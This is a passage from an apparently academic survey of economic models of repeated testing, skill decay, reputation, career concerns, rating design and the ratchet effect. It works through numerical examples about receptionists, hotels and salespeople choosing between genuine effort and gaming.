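When the test recurs every year, the two routes no longer cost 1 and 0.6. To keep a score one point higher for ever by gaming, the receptionist pays c₋ every year, which has a present value of c₋/(1 − β). To do it by learning, they pay c₊ now and then replace the fraction 1 − γ that fades each year:

c₊ + β(1 − γ)c₊/(1 − β) = c₊(1 − βγ)/(1 − β).

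Both expressions have the same denominator, so learning is the cheaper way to hold up the score only if

(1 − βγ)c₊ < c₋.

If the inequality runs the other way, no test design can get anyone to learn. Huang and colleagues prove this for any number of levels and any pass marks. Suppose the receptionist plans to learn one point this year. They could instead memorise that point and learn γ additional points next year. Their scores would be the same in both years, and their true skill would be the same after next year's learning. The original plan costs c₊ and the substitute costs c₋ + βγc₊, so the substitute costs less whenever c₋ is below (1 − βγ)c₊. The argument applies to every learned point in every year and doesn't depend on the reward or the pass marks.

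| β | γ | 1 − βγ | Learning one point and keeping it for ever | Memorising one point every year for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 10.5 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.525 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0975 | 1.95 | 12 |
| approaching 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no limit | no limit |

*Present values with c₊ = 1 and c₋ = 0.6.*

A patient receptionist who forgets half of what they learn each year and an impatient one who forgets 5% have the same factor of 0.525. Both would learn if gaming cost 0.6, though only just, but not if it cost 0.5. When patience and retention are both high, learning is the better choice even if gaming costs only a tenth as much as learning.

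Patience cannot make up for fast decay, since the factor never falls below 1 − γ. If half of a skill fades each year and faking it costs less than half as much as honest effort, even a perfectly patient agent will fake. An agent with β = 0.5 will likewise fake a skill that lasts forever if faking costs less than half as much as learning it.

Anything that lowers the discount factor β makes learning less attractive. When β and the retention rate γ are both 0.95, a 10% chance each year that the job ends lowers the effective β to 0.855, which nearly doubles 1 − βγ, from 0.0975 to about 0.19. The effect is smaller if the next employer also values Spanish.

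Huang and colleagues set c₊ = 1, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, which gives a factor of 0.28. They found no pass marks that elicit learning when the gaming cost c₋ was below 0.28, and began to find them just above it. In another simulation, they set c₊ = 1, c₋ = 0.5 and β = 0.8. Agents with a γ of 0.4 or 0.5 then face factors of 0.68 and 0.6, so they should never learn, but Huang and colleagues report that they swing between pure improvement and pure gaming. The substitution argument rules this out, so the error is probably in the simulation or in its measure, which is improvement as a share of total effort and is undefined when an agent makes no effort.

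### Fakes that last, and more frequent tests

Learning has this advantage only because fakes expire. If a forged certificate kept a fraction φ of its effect from one year to the next, maintaining a score by forgery would cost (1 − βφ)c₋/(1 − β). With β and γ at 0.8, a fake that kept 60% of its effect would have an effective cost of 0.31 per point, against 0.36 for learning, and nobody would learn. If fakes lasted as long as skills, forgery would have a lower effective cost than learning at every β, just as it does in a single test. A hotel that reuses its questions allows fakes to last, and so loses the benefit of testing repeatedly.

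Testing more often helps for the same reason. Suppose β and γ are both 0.8 over a year. Over half a year each is about 0.894, so their product is 0.8 and the factor 1 − βγ falls from 0.36 to 0.2. A receptionist who fakes now has to memorise two sets of answers a year, while one who learns replaces the same amount of faded skill as before, in two parts. More frequent checks did little for the salesperson's principal, but here each extra test adds to the work of cheating, provided that preparing a fake takes the same effort each time.

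### Why a high standard needs retention

The rule treats β and γ alike, but it determines only whether learning costs less than faking, not whether either is worth the supplement.

A receptionist who has reached the pass mark has to replace (1 − γ)μ points every year to stay there, at a cost of (1 − γ)μc₊. If this is more than the annual supplement r, nobody will keep it up, however patient they are. The highest standard that perfect patience can support is therefore

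μ = r/((1 − γ)c₊).

When r and c₊ are both 1, the limit is 2 points at γ = 0.5, 5 at γ = 0.8 and 20 at γ = 0.95. It grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

The difference arises because patience makes one-off costs, but not recurring ones, smaller relative to the benefits. Someone who values the future highly will pay a large sum once for a supplement that arrives every year, since the sum is small compared with the supplement's total value. Upkeep is due as often as the supplement arrives, so giving the future more weight raises the present value of both in the same proportion.

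For a beginner with no Spanish, reaching the pass mark μ at once and then maintaining that level costs μc₊(1 − βγ)/(1 − β). The supplement is worth r/(1 − β), so the beginner will aim for the pass mark only if μ is at most r/((1 − βγ)c₊). This limit is symmetric in β and γ.

| β | γ | Highest mark a beginner will learn for | Highest mark that someone who has reached it will keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
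| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 12.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.78 | 4.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10.26 | 19.59 |
| approaching 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | approaching 1 | 2 | no limit |

*With r = c₊ = 1 and c₋ = 0.6.*

The two receptionists with a factor of 0.525 are interchangeable as beginners, but once trained, the impatient one with a good memory will keep up a standard six times as high as the other's. The figures in the last column are lower than r/((1 − γ)c₊) because a trained receptionist can also stop learning, cover the growing gap with memorised answers for a year or two, and then give up the supplement, which is more tempting to an impatient person.

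High retention alone does not get beginners to a high standard. Even if the skill never fades, someone with β = 0.5 will accept an effort cost of at most 2 for a supplement of 1 a year. To get more from beginners, a hotel has to raise the supplement or split the standard into stages with a reward at each. Huang and colleagues therefore go on to study ladders of tests, and find that patience and retention can partly compensate for each other on them.

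### Who learns, who fakes and who gives up

The choice also depends on how far a receptionist is from the pass mark. With β = γ = 0.8 and the same costs and supplement, receptionists divide as follows.

| Pass mark | Do nothing | Memorise | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | nobody | nobody | everyone below the mark |
| 4 | skill below 2.2 | nobody | 2.2 to 4 |
| 4.3 | skill below 2.63 | 2.63 to 2.9 | 2.9 to 4.3 |
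| 5 | skill below 3.33 | 3.33 to 5 | nobody |

At a pass mark of 4.3, people with middling skill cheat. A receptionist with a skill of 2.7 is 1.6 points short. Learning those points costs 1.6 now and 0.86 in every later year, slightly more than the supplement is worth. Memorising them costs 0.96, just less than one year's supplement. So the receptionist cheats once, and a year later their skill has fallen to 2.16, too low even for cheating to be worthwhile. Someone with a skill of 3.5 is only 0.8 points short, and the supplement more than covers the cost of learning and upkeep.

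The pass mark at which cheating first appears follows from two break-even points. Learning and keeping it up is worthwhile for anyone with a skill of at least 1.8μ − 5. Cheating for a single year is worthwhile for anyone within r/c₋ = 1.67 points of the mark. At low pass marks, everyone close enough to cheat for a year is also close enough to learn, and learning pays better. The two points coincide at μ = 4.17, and above that mark some people can profit from a year's cheating but not from learning. In general this happens at

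μ = r(c₋ − (1 − β)c₊)/(β(1 − γ)c₊c₋),

which approaches r/((1 − γ)c₊) as β approaches 1, and grows without limit as γ does.

Huang and colleagues also derive a second, higher cut-off, beyond which nobody learns. In the example it is 4.63. Between 4.52 and 4.63, some people very close to the mark still learn, because a higher skill this year leaves a smaller gap to fake next year, but after that they drop out. Huang and colleagues write that this cut-off also approaches r/((1 − γ)c₊) as agents become perfectly patient, but the formula in their appendix gives a higher limit, which in the example is 8.33 instead of 5. The practical conclusion is the same, because above 5 the upkeep costs more than the supplement and nobody's skill lasts.

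The hotel's best pass mark is therefore lower than the highest one that some people will learn for. Raising it from 4 to 5 would make every learner cheat or drop out, and average skill would eventually fall to zero. At a pass mark of 4, anyone who starts with a skill of at least 2.2 ends up at 4 and stays there.

These exact boundaries depend on constant unit costs. A receptionist in the model can go from nothing to fluency in one year at the same cost per point, which no real language learner can do. If learning became harder the faster one did it, a beginner would spread it over several years, and patience would matter more at the start because the first supplement would take longer to arrive. People would also mix learning and memorising more often. With constant costs and no boost from passing, each person uses only one of them in any given year.

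### Earlier models of accumulating effort

Huang and colleagues describe the model in *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) as the closest earlier one to theirs. In that paper, a teacher grades a student over several rounds. In its example, the student has one unit of effort per round. Copying in the test adds 3 to the test score, looking up homework answers adds 3 to the homework score, and studying adds 1 to both. The grade is a weighted average of the two scores.

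In a single round, studying adds 1 to the grade whatever the weights are. Cheating on whichever score has the larger weight adds at least 1.5, so the student cheats. This result depends on how much cheating raises a score. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, whose one-round model Harris and colleagues extended, showed that a single assessment can elicit honest work if cheating is not too effective. If cheating added only 1.5 to one score, an equally weighted grade would rise by 0.75 from cheating and by 1 from studying. Studying can be the better choice in a single round when it helps with several parts of a test and each form of cheating helps with only one. The receptionist's test gives a single score and faking always takes less effort, so one round cannot elicit honest work there.

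With equal weights, a unit of studying adds 1 to the grade in the current round and in every later one, because knowledge carries forward, while a unit of cheating adds 1.5 only in the current round. A student therefore studies in every round except the last, and cheats in that one. A three-round course produces two rounds of studying, while a single exam produces none.

In Harris and colleagues' model, students retain only part of what they study, but they retain it permanently, and every round's grade counts equally. Under these assumptions, even slight retention will make students study if the course is long enough. A student who retains a tenth of each unit of studying will study while more than five further rounds remain, and one who retains a hundredth will study while more than fifty remain.

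Continuing decay removes that option. If knowledge fades by a fraction 1 − γ every round, a unit of studying adds at most 1/(1 − γ) to the student's total grades, however long the course. A unit of cheating adds 1.5, so studying can add more only if γ is above 1/3. For a student who also discounts later grades, the condition is βγ > 1/3. This is the same rule as the receptionist's, since a point gained by cheating takes two thirds as much effort as a point gained by studying. Harris and colleagues named discounted accumulation as a question for later work.

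They also proved that if the teacher can elicit a pattern of effort with a grading rule under which better work never lowers the grade, the teacher can also elicit it with a weighted average, as long as the weights can change from round to round.

### When improvement takes time

In the models so far, learning raises the score at once. *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (Xie, Tan and Zhang, 2024) instead studies applicants who make a single effort k at the start and then improve gradually until they meet the standard. Acceptance is worth 1 when it comes, so an applicant who waits H periods gets a payoff of β^H − k. Patience matters here because the reward is delayed, and the applicant has nothing to maintain.

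Xie and colleagues measure qualification by how closely an applicant's mix of skills matches an ideal profile, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger effort shortens the wait to meet the standard, and applicants who start closer to the ideal also improve faster. An applicant who starts at 0.6 and faces a standard of 0.8 will make an effort if β is above 0.58. At β = 0.9, the best effort is about 0.21, followed by a wait of three periods. A standard of 0.95 requires a β of at least 0.80, and 0.99 requires at least 0.87. In their simulations based on the scores of 1,000 synthetic students, the standard that produces the most total improvement is lower when people are less patient, and the improvement is smaller.

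When applicants can also manipulate their scores, Xie and colleagues need a chance of catching them, which the receptionist's hotel did not. An accepted applicant never takes the test again, so manipulation has to work only until acceptance, and retention gives honest effort no advantage. Manipulators avoid suspicion by imitating the fastest honest improver, and the decision-maker permanently excludes anyone it catches. Xie and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently high standards, nobody manipulates if the probability of detection is above a certain threshold. The threshold is higher for less patient applicants, because manipulation brings acceptance sooner.

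Below that probability, again only applicants in the middle cheat. Those just short of the standard can reach it honestly with very little effort, so they have no reason to risk being caught, and those far below it would have to fake too much. With no detection, the applicants closest to the standard cheat as well.

Xie and colleagues then add forgetting, so an applicant who invests effort k no longer reaches the ideal profile but ends up between it and their starting point, closer to the start if k is small. They conclude that no applicant will ever invest more than 0.35, and that forgetting therefore severely limits improvement on demanding tasks. This cap cannot hold for very patient applicants. Someone who starts at 0.3 needs an effort of at least 0.72 to meet a standard of 0.95. If they hardly mind waiting, acceptance is worth almost 1 to them, so the effort is worthwhile.

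Patience offsets forgetting in this model because the applicant keeps the reward after passing once, so forgetting only requires a larger initial effort. The receptionist, by contrast, has to pass again every year. If acceptance had to be renewed annually, the applicant would also have to maintain the skill every year, and a higher β would no longer be enough to offset forgetting.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), a companion paper by Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, returns to repeated tests and covers people who consider only the current test. It compares those who never learn with those who never cheat over a series of tests that become harder and offer larger rewards, and examines which series leave the honest group better off in the long run. People who ignore the future have an effective β of zero, so for them honesty always costs more than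 cheating at the time of the test, and any advantage appears only later.

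## Reputation as the thing that persists

The receptionist carries a skill from one year to the next. An agent can also carry a reputation, meaning what other people believe about the agent or how they rate them. Unlike a skill, which fades at its own rate, a reputation changes whenever other people see a new result and give less weight to the old ones.

### Career concerns

Career concerns are incentives that come from wanting the market to believe one is able. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that they would often be enough to make managers work efficiently without a bonus. Holmstrom built a model to find out when this is true.

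Each year a manager produces output equal to ability plus effort plus luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows exactly how able the manager is. Employers compete for the manager and pay a wage in advance equal to the output they expect, so this year's effort cannot change this year's wage. But it can raise later wages, because a good result makes employers think the manager is more able.

Employers estimate ability with a weighted average. After each year they subtract the effort they expected from the output, give what remains a weight of K, and give their old estimate a weight of 1 − K. One extra unit of output therefore raises next year's wage by K. A year later a newer result has displaced part of it, so the wage is higher by K(1 − K), then by K(1 − K)², and so on. The manager values the whole series at

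βK + β²K(1 − K) + β³K(1 − K)² + … = βK/(1 − β(1 − K)).

At β = 0.9, a manager with only a reputation to gain raises effort until its marginal cost reaches 0.82 when K = 0.5, or 0.64 when K = 0.2. A manager who kept every extra unit of output would raise effort until its marginal cost reached 1.

In Holmstrom's model, ability changes at random each year, and K depends on the variance of those changes relative to the variance of luck. Once employers' uncertainty has settled, this ratio equals K²/(1 − K), so K is 0.5 when the ratio is 0.5 and 0.2 when it is 0.05. If ability changes faster or results are less noisy, employers rely more on the latest result, and the manager gets the reward for effort sooner.

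Employers correctly anticipate how hard the manager will work and subtract the effect from output when they judge ability, so on average the wage equals true output. The manager still has to work, because employers would read lower output as a sign of lower ability, a situation Holmstrom compares to a rat race.

As β approaches 1, the formula approaches 1 for any K above zero, and the manager's effort approaches the efficient level. This is Fama's conclusion, and it is the clearest case in this literature of patience completely replacing per-period incentives. It also requires a risk-neutral manager, because a wage that follows reputation gives no protection against bad luck.

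A bonus can only partly make up for impatience. Suppose employers pay the manager half of each year's output as a bonus. Competition then sets the fixed wage at half of expected output, which halves the incentive from reputation. At K = 0.5, the total incentive is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.91, far below the 1.32 obtained by adding the bonus to the full reputation incentive.

### Why effort fades when ability is fixed

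Now suppose ability never changes. Employers' estimate of it averages over a lengthening record, so each new result moves the estimate less. If their initial information is as precise as one year's result, a unit of effort in year t raises the wage in each later year s by 1/s. At β = 0.9, the present value of those raises in the year of the effort is 1.56 for year 1, 0.53 for year 10 and 0.15 for year 50.

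A manager at the start of a career works harder than is efficient, and one with a long record works too little. By then employers know the manager's ability almost exactly, so more effort would barely change their estimate. Holmstrom concludes that the case for adding explicit incentives is weakest early in a career.

These figures use a corrected version of the model. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, points out that one of Holmstrom's sums starts a year too early, which would let effort raise a wage that employers have already paid. The correction doesn't change the main results. Heinsalu adds that effort falls to zero only if even the first bit of effort is unpleasant. If the manager would do some work for pleasure, effort falls to that level and stays there.

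Reputation can also reward the wrong amount of effort when output is not the sum of ability and effort. In one of Holmstrom's examples, output is ability times effort, with no luck and no discounting. Suppose the variance of the yearly change in ability is 0.1. For a manager whose ability is 1.5, the efficient reward for a unit of effort is 1.5, but reputation gives 2.35. For one whose ability is 0.5, the efficient reward is 0.5, but reputation gives 0.35. The more able manager therefore works too much and the less able one too little, and more patience would not correct either problem.

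### Stocks and averages

In the last section, high retention made effort more worthwhile, but in Holmstrom's model, a longer-lasting belief makes effort less worthwhile. The results differ because skill is a stock that effort adds to, whereas this kind of reputation is an average, so more weight on past performance leaves less weight on new performance.

If reputation is a stock, a unit of effort adds a full unit to it, and a fraction γ of that unit survives each period. The unit is worth β/(1 − βγ) from next period onward. If reputation is instead an average with the same persistence, old results keep a weight of γ and a new result gets 1 − γ, so a unit of effort is worth β(1 − γ)/(1 − βγ). This is the career-concerns formula with K = 1 − γ. Its denominator, 1 − βγ, is the same term that determined the choice between learning and faking.

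| γ | Stock, β = 0.9 | Average, β = 0.9 | Stock, β = 0.99 | Average, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 3.21 | 0.64 | 4.76 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 6.21 | 0.31 | 16.64 | 0.83 |

*Value today of the future benefits from one unit of effort.*

A unit of effort adds a total of 1 to an average, and persistence only determines how thinly that 1 is spread over later periods. A perfectly patient agent does not care about the delay, so all the entries in an average's column approach 1 as β approaches 1. In a stock, persistence increases the total, which approaches 1/(1 − γ), so persistence matters however patient the agent is.

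One more satisfied guest can barely raise the rating of a hotel that averages 4.6 stars over 2,000 reviews, although that rating is very persistent. Money the same hotel spends on soundproofing has its full effect on the rooms, and the improvement lasts for years.

### A firm whose customers come only once

The hotel was the principal when it tested its receptionists, but it is the agent in its dealings with guests, who pay before they know how hard the staff will work. Most guests never come back. *Persistence in a dynamic moral hazard game* (Bohren, 2024) studies a firm in this position.

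The firm chooses effort a at every moment, at a cost of a²/2. Past effort builds up a stock of quality X, which customers can see, and which decays at rate θ and also moves at random. Current quality is

(1 − λ)a + λX,

where λ is the weight of past effort. Customers cannot see current effort, so they pay for the quality they expect.

If λ = 0, only current effort matters, and the firm exerts none. Customers know this and pay nothing. This holds at every positive discount rate r, although the firm would earn more if it could commit to effort.

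If λ is positive, a unit of effort adds one unit to the stock, which initially raises the price by λ. That gain decays at rate θ and the firm discounts it at rate r, so its total value is λ/(r + θ). The firm works until the last unit of effort costs that much, so its effort is λ/(r + θ). Bohren proves that the firm exerts this effort when quality is high, and that this is the only equilibrium.

Persistence adds to the firm's profit in two ways. Effort raises future prices, and the gain from this, net of the cost of effort, is approximately

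λ²/(2(r + θ)²).

The other gain comes from what customers believe. Because they know that the firm has a reason to work, they pay for the effort they cannot see, which adds approximately

(1 − λ)λ/(r + θ).

For given r and θ, this second term is highest at λ = 0.5. A lower λ weakens the firm's reason to work, and a higher λ means current effort matters little to current customers.

| r | θ | Effort | Gain from future prices | Gain from customers' trust |
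|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 5.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

*With λ = 0.5, when quality is high.*

Since r and θ enter only through their sum, the larger of the two dominates. If a hotel's quality decays at θ = 0.5 a year, cutting r from 0.05 to 0.01 raises its effort by only 8%, and even perfect patience would raise it by only 10%. Cutting θ from 0.5 to 0.1, for example by spending on the building instead of on flowers, more than triples its effort. For a hotel with r = 0.5 and θ = 0.05, which may be close to bankruptcy, more durable quality hardly helps.

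Some moral hazard always remains. An extra unit of effort improves current quality by 1 − λ and future quality by an amount worth λ/(r + θ), so the efficient effort is the sum of the two. The firm takes only the second into account. At λ = 0.5 its effort is 0.5 too low whatever r and θ are, because customers have already paid for current quality and even a very patient firm gains nothing from improving it.

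Persistence also stops motivating effort when there is nothing more to gain. In a variant of Bohren's model where customers have a limited budget, a firm of middling quality works hardest, while a high-quality firm cuts back and relies on the quality it has built up until it has to rebuild. The more patient the firm, the higher the quality at which it starts to cut back.

A stock may give no incentive if its value depends on what others do. Bohren's example is a government that invests in a country's intellectual capital and earns tax on private innovation. Innovators benefit from this capital only if the government is also investing in it. In one equilibrium both sides invest, but in another neither does, because each expects the other not to.

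### Why patience alone fails

In Bohren's model, even a very patient firm makes no effort when λ = 0. The folk theorems, which let patient players sustain almost anything, don't apply here because they require either long-lived parties who can reward each other or results that separate effort from bad luck well enough, and Bohren's firm has neither.

One-time guests cannot withhold money after bad results and pay it out after good ones, as the salesperson's principal could. They can only refuse to pay for good service, and that refusal destroys value, as punishment did for the two partners.

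Continuous noise also makes frequent punishment very inefficient. Suppose a hotel's online score varies continuously. By slacking, the hotel saves 1 a year and lowers its score over that year by one standard deviation of the year's random variation. Guests punish the hotel whenever the change in its score is among the worst 5% that a hotel that doesn't slack would see, and they make the punishment just large enough to deter slacking.

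| How often guests check the score | Each punishment must cost the hotel | Yearly loss to an honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 4.77 | 0.24 |
| Every month | 2.22 | 1.33 |
| Every week | 1.20 | 3.12 |
| Every day | 0.49 | 8.9 |

Over a short interval, luck affects results much more than effort does, so an honest hotel fails the test almost as often as a slack one. With monthly checks, the punishments already cost an honest hotel more than the 1 a year it could save by slacking. Even if guests punish only the worst 0.13% of days, an honest hotel loses about 5.4 a year, and each punishment has to wipe out about 11 years of savings from slacking.

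As with the partners, patience does not reduce the average loss from these punishments. A yearly check would keep that loss small, but Bohren's firm sees every change in its stock of quality as it happens, so it could reduce its effort partway through the year, as Radner's salesperson did.

Bohren gives a more general argument. The firm works only if good results improve its prospects. When its prospects are already the best they can be, they cannot improve, so they cannot depend on results and the firm does not work. Its best possible position is then worth no more than one in which it never works, so incentives fail at every lower position too. This does not happen when the firm has a stock of quality, because its incentives can be strong at most levels of quality and weak only where its prospects peak.

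### Good news and bad news

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) studies a firm that can invest or disinvest in quality that customers do not observe directly, such as the cleanliness of a hotel's kitchen. The firm's reputation is the probability customers assign to its quality being high. Quality depends on past investment and persists, so a firm that invests today is likely to have high quality for some time.

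How reputation affects investment depends on the kind of news that reaches customers. Suppose they learn only from good news, such as an award that only a good restaurant can win. An award raises the restaurant's reputation to 1, so a restaurant with a reputation of 0.2 gains 0.8 from it, while one with a reputation of 0.9 gains only 0.1. The incentive to invest falls as reputation rises. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find a single equilibrium, in which a firm works when its reputation is low and shirks when it is high. Reputation settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it started.

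Now suppose customers learn only from bad news, such as an outbreak of food poisoning, which never happens at a good restaurant. The news lowers reputation to 0, so the restaurant with a reputation of 0.9 has 0.9 to lose, while the one with a reputation of 0.2 has only 0.2 to lose. Incentives therefore rise with reputation, and firms with a poor reputation have little reason to improve. As a result, one piece of early bad luck can decide a firm's future.

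The bad-news case also has a range of equilibria, which differ in the level of reputation at which firms start to invest. Patience does not determine which one occurs, because customers' expectations can confirm themselves. If they expect a firm with a reputation of 0.5 to invest, no news is a sign of good quality, so its reputation rises and it has something to protect. If they expect it to shirk, its reputation drifts down and shirking is its best response.

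### Reputations that fade

In another line of research, reputation is a belief about what sort of player the agent is. If customers think there is a small chance that a hotel is committed to always working hard, even against its interests, an ordinary hotel can profit from imitating a committed one. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, show that such a reputation cannot last forever if customers see only noisy results.

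An example from Cripps and colleagues, adapted here, is a game between a hotel and a series of guests who each book a premium or a basic room.

| | Guest books premium | Guest books basic |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel works | hotel 2, guest 3 | hotel 0, guest 2 |
| Hotel slacks | hotel 3, guest 0 | hotel 1, guest 1 |

Slacking always earns the hotel 1 more than working, so in a single round the hotel slacks, the guest books a basic room, and the hotel earns 1. If the hotel could commit to working, it would earn 2. Suppose each guest leaves one public review, which is good with probability 0.9 if the hotel worked and 0.3 if it slacked.

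If guests know the hotel is ordinary, it can earn at most 2 − 0.1/0.6 = 1.83, however patient it is. In one equilibrium with this payoff, the hotel works half the time and guests almost always book a basic room after a bad review. The hotel loses the other 0.17 because of bad reviews it did not deserve. The hotel does better here than under continuous noise because each review is informative and the hotel cannot change its effort halfway through a guest's stay.

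A small initial chance that the hotel is committed removes even that loss, at least on average. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1992 that a sufficiently patient hotel then earns close to 2 in every equilibrium, which patience alone could not achieve.

But this gain is temporary. If the ordinary hotel always worked, guests would expect the same share of good reviews from both sorts of hotel. They would then learn nothing from a review, so bad reviews would do no harm and the hotel would have no reason to work. The ordinary hotel must therefore slack occasionally, which makes its reviews slightly worse on average than a committed hotel's. If it works four times in five, 78% of its reviews are good, against 90% for a committed hotel. Guests' odds that it is committed then typically fall by a factor of ten about every 37 reviews.

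Cripps and colleagues prove that guests almost surely learn the truth eventually, and that play then approaches an equilibrium of the game without any doubt about the hotel. Their proof covers more complicated strategies than the simple argument above, and does not rely on it. The key step is that once guests are nearly certain, in either direction, one more review hardly changes their minds. A single lapse then barely harms the hotel's reputation, so the hotel lapses many times, and together these lapses reveal the truth.

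This does not contradict the result of Fudenberg and Levine, which fixes the initial doubt and then considers a sufficiently patient hotel. Such a hotel gets most of its discounted payoff from the good years at the start. If the hotel's patience is fixed instead, however high, the doubt eventually becomes too small to motivate it. The short-run result matters more to a new hotel, and the long-run result matters more to guests who arrive late or an analyst studying an established hotel.

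Noise is essential here because if guests could see effort perfectly, one lapse would expose an ordinary hotel, and the threat of exposure could keep it exerting effort forever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, study the case in which the agent cannot observe its own reputation.

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing doubt about the agent. In Holmstrom's model, changes in ability do this. For a hotel, it could be a change of owner or manager that guests cannot see. A lasting reputation is useful to the principal only while it can still change, because a belief that is fixed for ever gives the agent no incentive.

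### How long a rating should remember

In the models so far, people draw the best conclusions they can from everything they see. But a school inspectorate or a booking site can decide what others see. Hörner and Lambert (2021), in *Motivational Ratings*, ask which rating gets the most effort out of a worker with career concerns. In their model, employers see only the rating and pay a wage equal to the output they expect given it.

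Telling employers everything can be the worst choice. In one of Hörner and Lambert's examples, the rater has one signal that depends only on effort and another that depends only on ability. If employers see both, they set the wage using only the ability signal, so the worker has no reason to exert effort. If they see only a mixture of the two, they can mistake effort for ability, which gives the worker a reason to exert it. The best weight on the effort signal rises with employers' uncertainty about ability. When the variance of ability is eight times that of the noise, the best weight is 0.75 and the worker's effort is 1.33β. At β = 0.75, effort equals 1, the efficient level.

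A rater with only one signal can do the same by mixing old results with new ones. In the main model, time is continuous, the worker's discount rate is r, and ability drifts back toward the average. The unit of time is chosen so that it does so at a rate of 1. If employers see every result, they forget old ones at a rate κ, which is higher when ability is more changeable or results are less noisy. The worker's reward for a unit of effort is then

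(κ − 1)/(κ + r).

At κ = 4 this cannot exceed 0.75, no matter how patient the worker is, because today's good impression loses its value as ability returns to the average.

If the rater publishes a single score in which the weight of each result fades at a constant rate, the most motivating rate is κ√r, where r is the worker's discount rate and κ is the rate at which employers would discount past results if they saw everything. The weights should therefore fade more slowly than κ when r is below 1 and faster when r is above 1, because a patient worker will work for a small gain that lasts, while an impatient one needs a score that reacts at once.

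The best rating is the sum of two such scores. One decays at rate κ, which keeps the rating informative about the worker's current ability, so employers take it into account. The other decays at r, the worker's own discount rate, and extends the reward for effort into the future.

| Worker's discount rate r | Employers see everything | Best single score | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.72 |
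| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

*Reward for one unit of effort at κ = 4. The efficient level is 1.*

At r = 0.1 the slow score starts with only about 6% of the fast one's weight. One unit of time later the fast score has almost vanished, and the slow score supplies three quarters of a result's remaining weight. This small but lasting weight is enough to raise the reward from 0.73 to the efficient level. For r between 0.5 and 3, the design of the rating hardly matters because the loss from hiding information is about as large as the gain, so a well-designed rating is mainly useful when workers are patient.

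Reputation can give a very patient worker too much incentive. At a discount rate of r = 0.02, the best rating makes the worker put in far more effort than is efficient. Hörner and Lambert note that the rater can correct this by adding random noise, which always lowers effort.

The best design can also count old successes against the worker. Suppose a worker has three periods, and the rating in the last combines the results of the first two. Ability is constant, and its variance is again eight times that of luck. At β = 0.9 the best weights are 0.28 on the older result and 0.72 on the newer one. At β = 0.5 they are −0.55 and 1.55. They become equal only as β approaches 1. An impatient worker's first effort hardly responds to a rating two periods away, so the older result mostly reveals ability. Subtracting it makes the rating reflect recent effort more closely. Firms do something similar when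 they judge managers against the previous year's performance, a practice that seems to punish success.

All of this assumes a rater who sticks to a published formula and cares most about effort. A family using a rating to choose a surgeon wants to know who is best, and would be better off seeing everything. The two aims do not always conflict, though. Many rating systems use a moving window, which counts every result from, say, the past year equally and then drops it. Hörner and Lambert prove that the best gradually fading score elicits more effort than any such window, and for many values of r and κ it also gives employers more information about ability.

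## When patience works against the principal

Judging a manager against last year's result can strengthen incentives if the manager is impatient and a rater has fixed the formula in advance. With a patient manager it can weaken them, because a good result this year makes every later year harder. In such cases a bad result now raises later rewards, so an agent who cares more about the future works less.

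### Targets that rise with results

Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, writes that using current performance to set future targets is almost universal in economic planning. Private firms do it too. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, gives the example of sales staff whose bonus depends on beating a quota that the firm adjusts based on past sales.

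Suppose a salesperson gains b for every sale above the quota and loses b for every sale below it. Each month the firm moves the quota a fraction λ of the way towards the latest result. One extra sale earns b now, but it raises next month's quota by λ, the following month's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. After subtracting those losses, the extra sale is worth

b × (1 − β)/(1 − β(1 − λ)).

The salesperson's losses follow the same series as the raises that motivated Holmstrom's manager, but with the opposite sign. At λ = 0.5, the salesperson keeps two thirds of the bonus if β = 0.5, 18% if β = 0.9 and 2% if β = 0.99.

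At β = 0.9, the firm could restore the full incentive by making the bonus 5.5 times as large. Lazear argued in 1986 that such strong incentives overcome the ratchet effect with no loss of efficiency when workers are risk-neutral. Robert Gibbons replied a year later that Lazear had implicitly assumed the firm could make long-term commitments.

### Why the principal's promise matters

A principal can create a ratchet without a formula, just by using what it learns. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) study a regulator that pays a firm to carry out the same project in two periods. The firm knows its inherent cost, but the regulator sees only the final cost, which the firm can reduce through hidden effort.

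Suppose a city reimburses a bus contractor's costs and pays a fee on top. The inherent cost of the route is 10 for some contractors and 9.5 for others. Effort e lowers that cost by e and costs the contractor e²/2, so the efficient effort is 1, at a cost to the contractor of 0.5. With that effort, the route costs 9 for a high-cost contractor and 8.5 for a low-cost one. If the city knew which type it had hired, it could pay either one a fee of 0.5.

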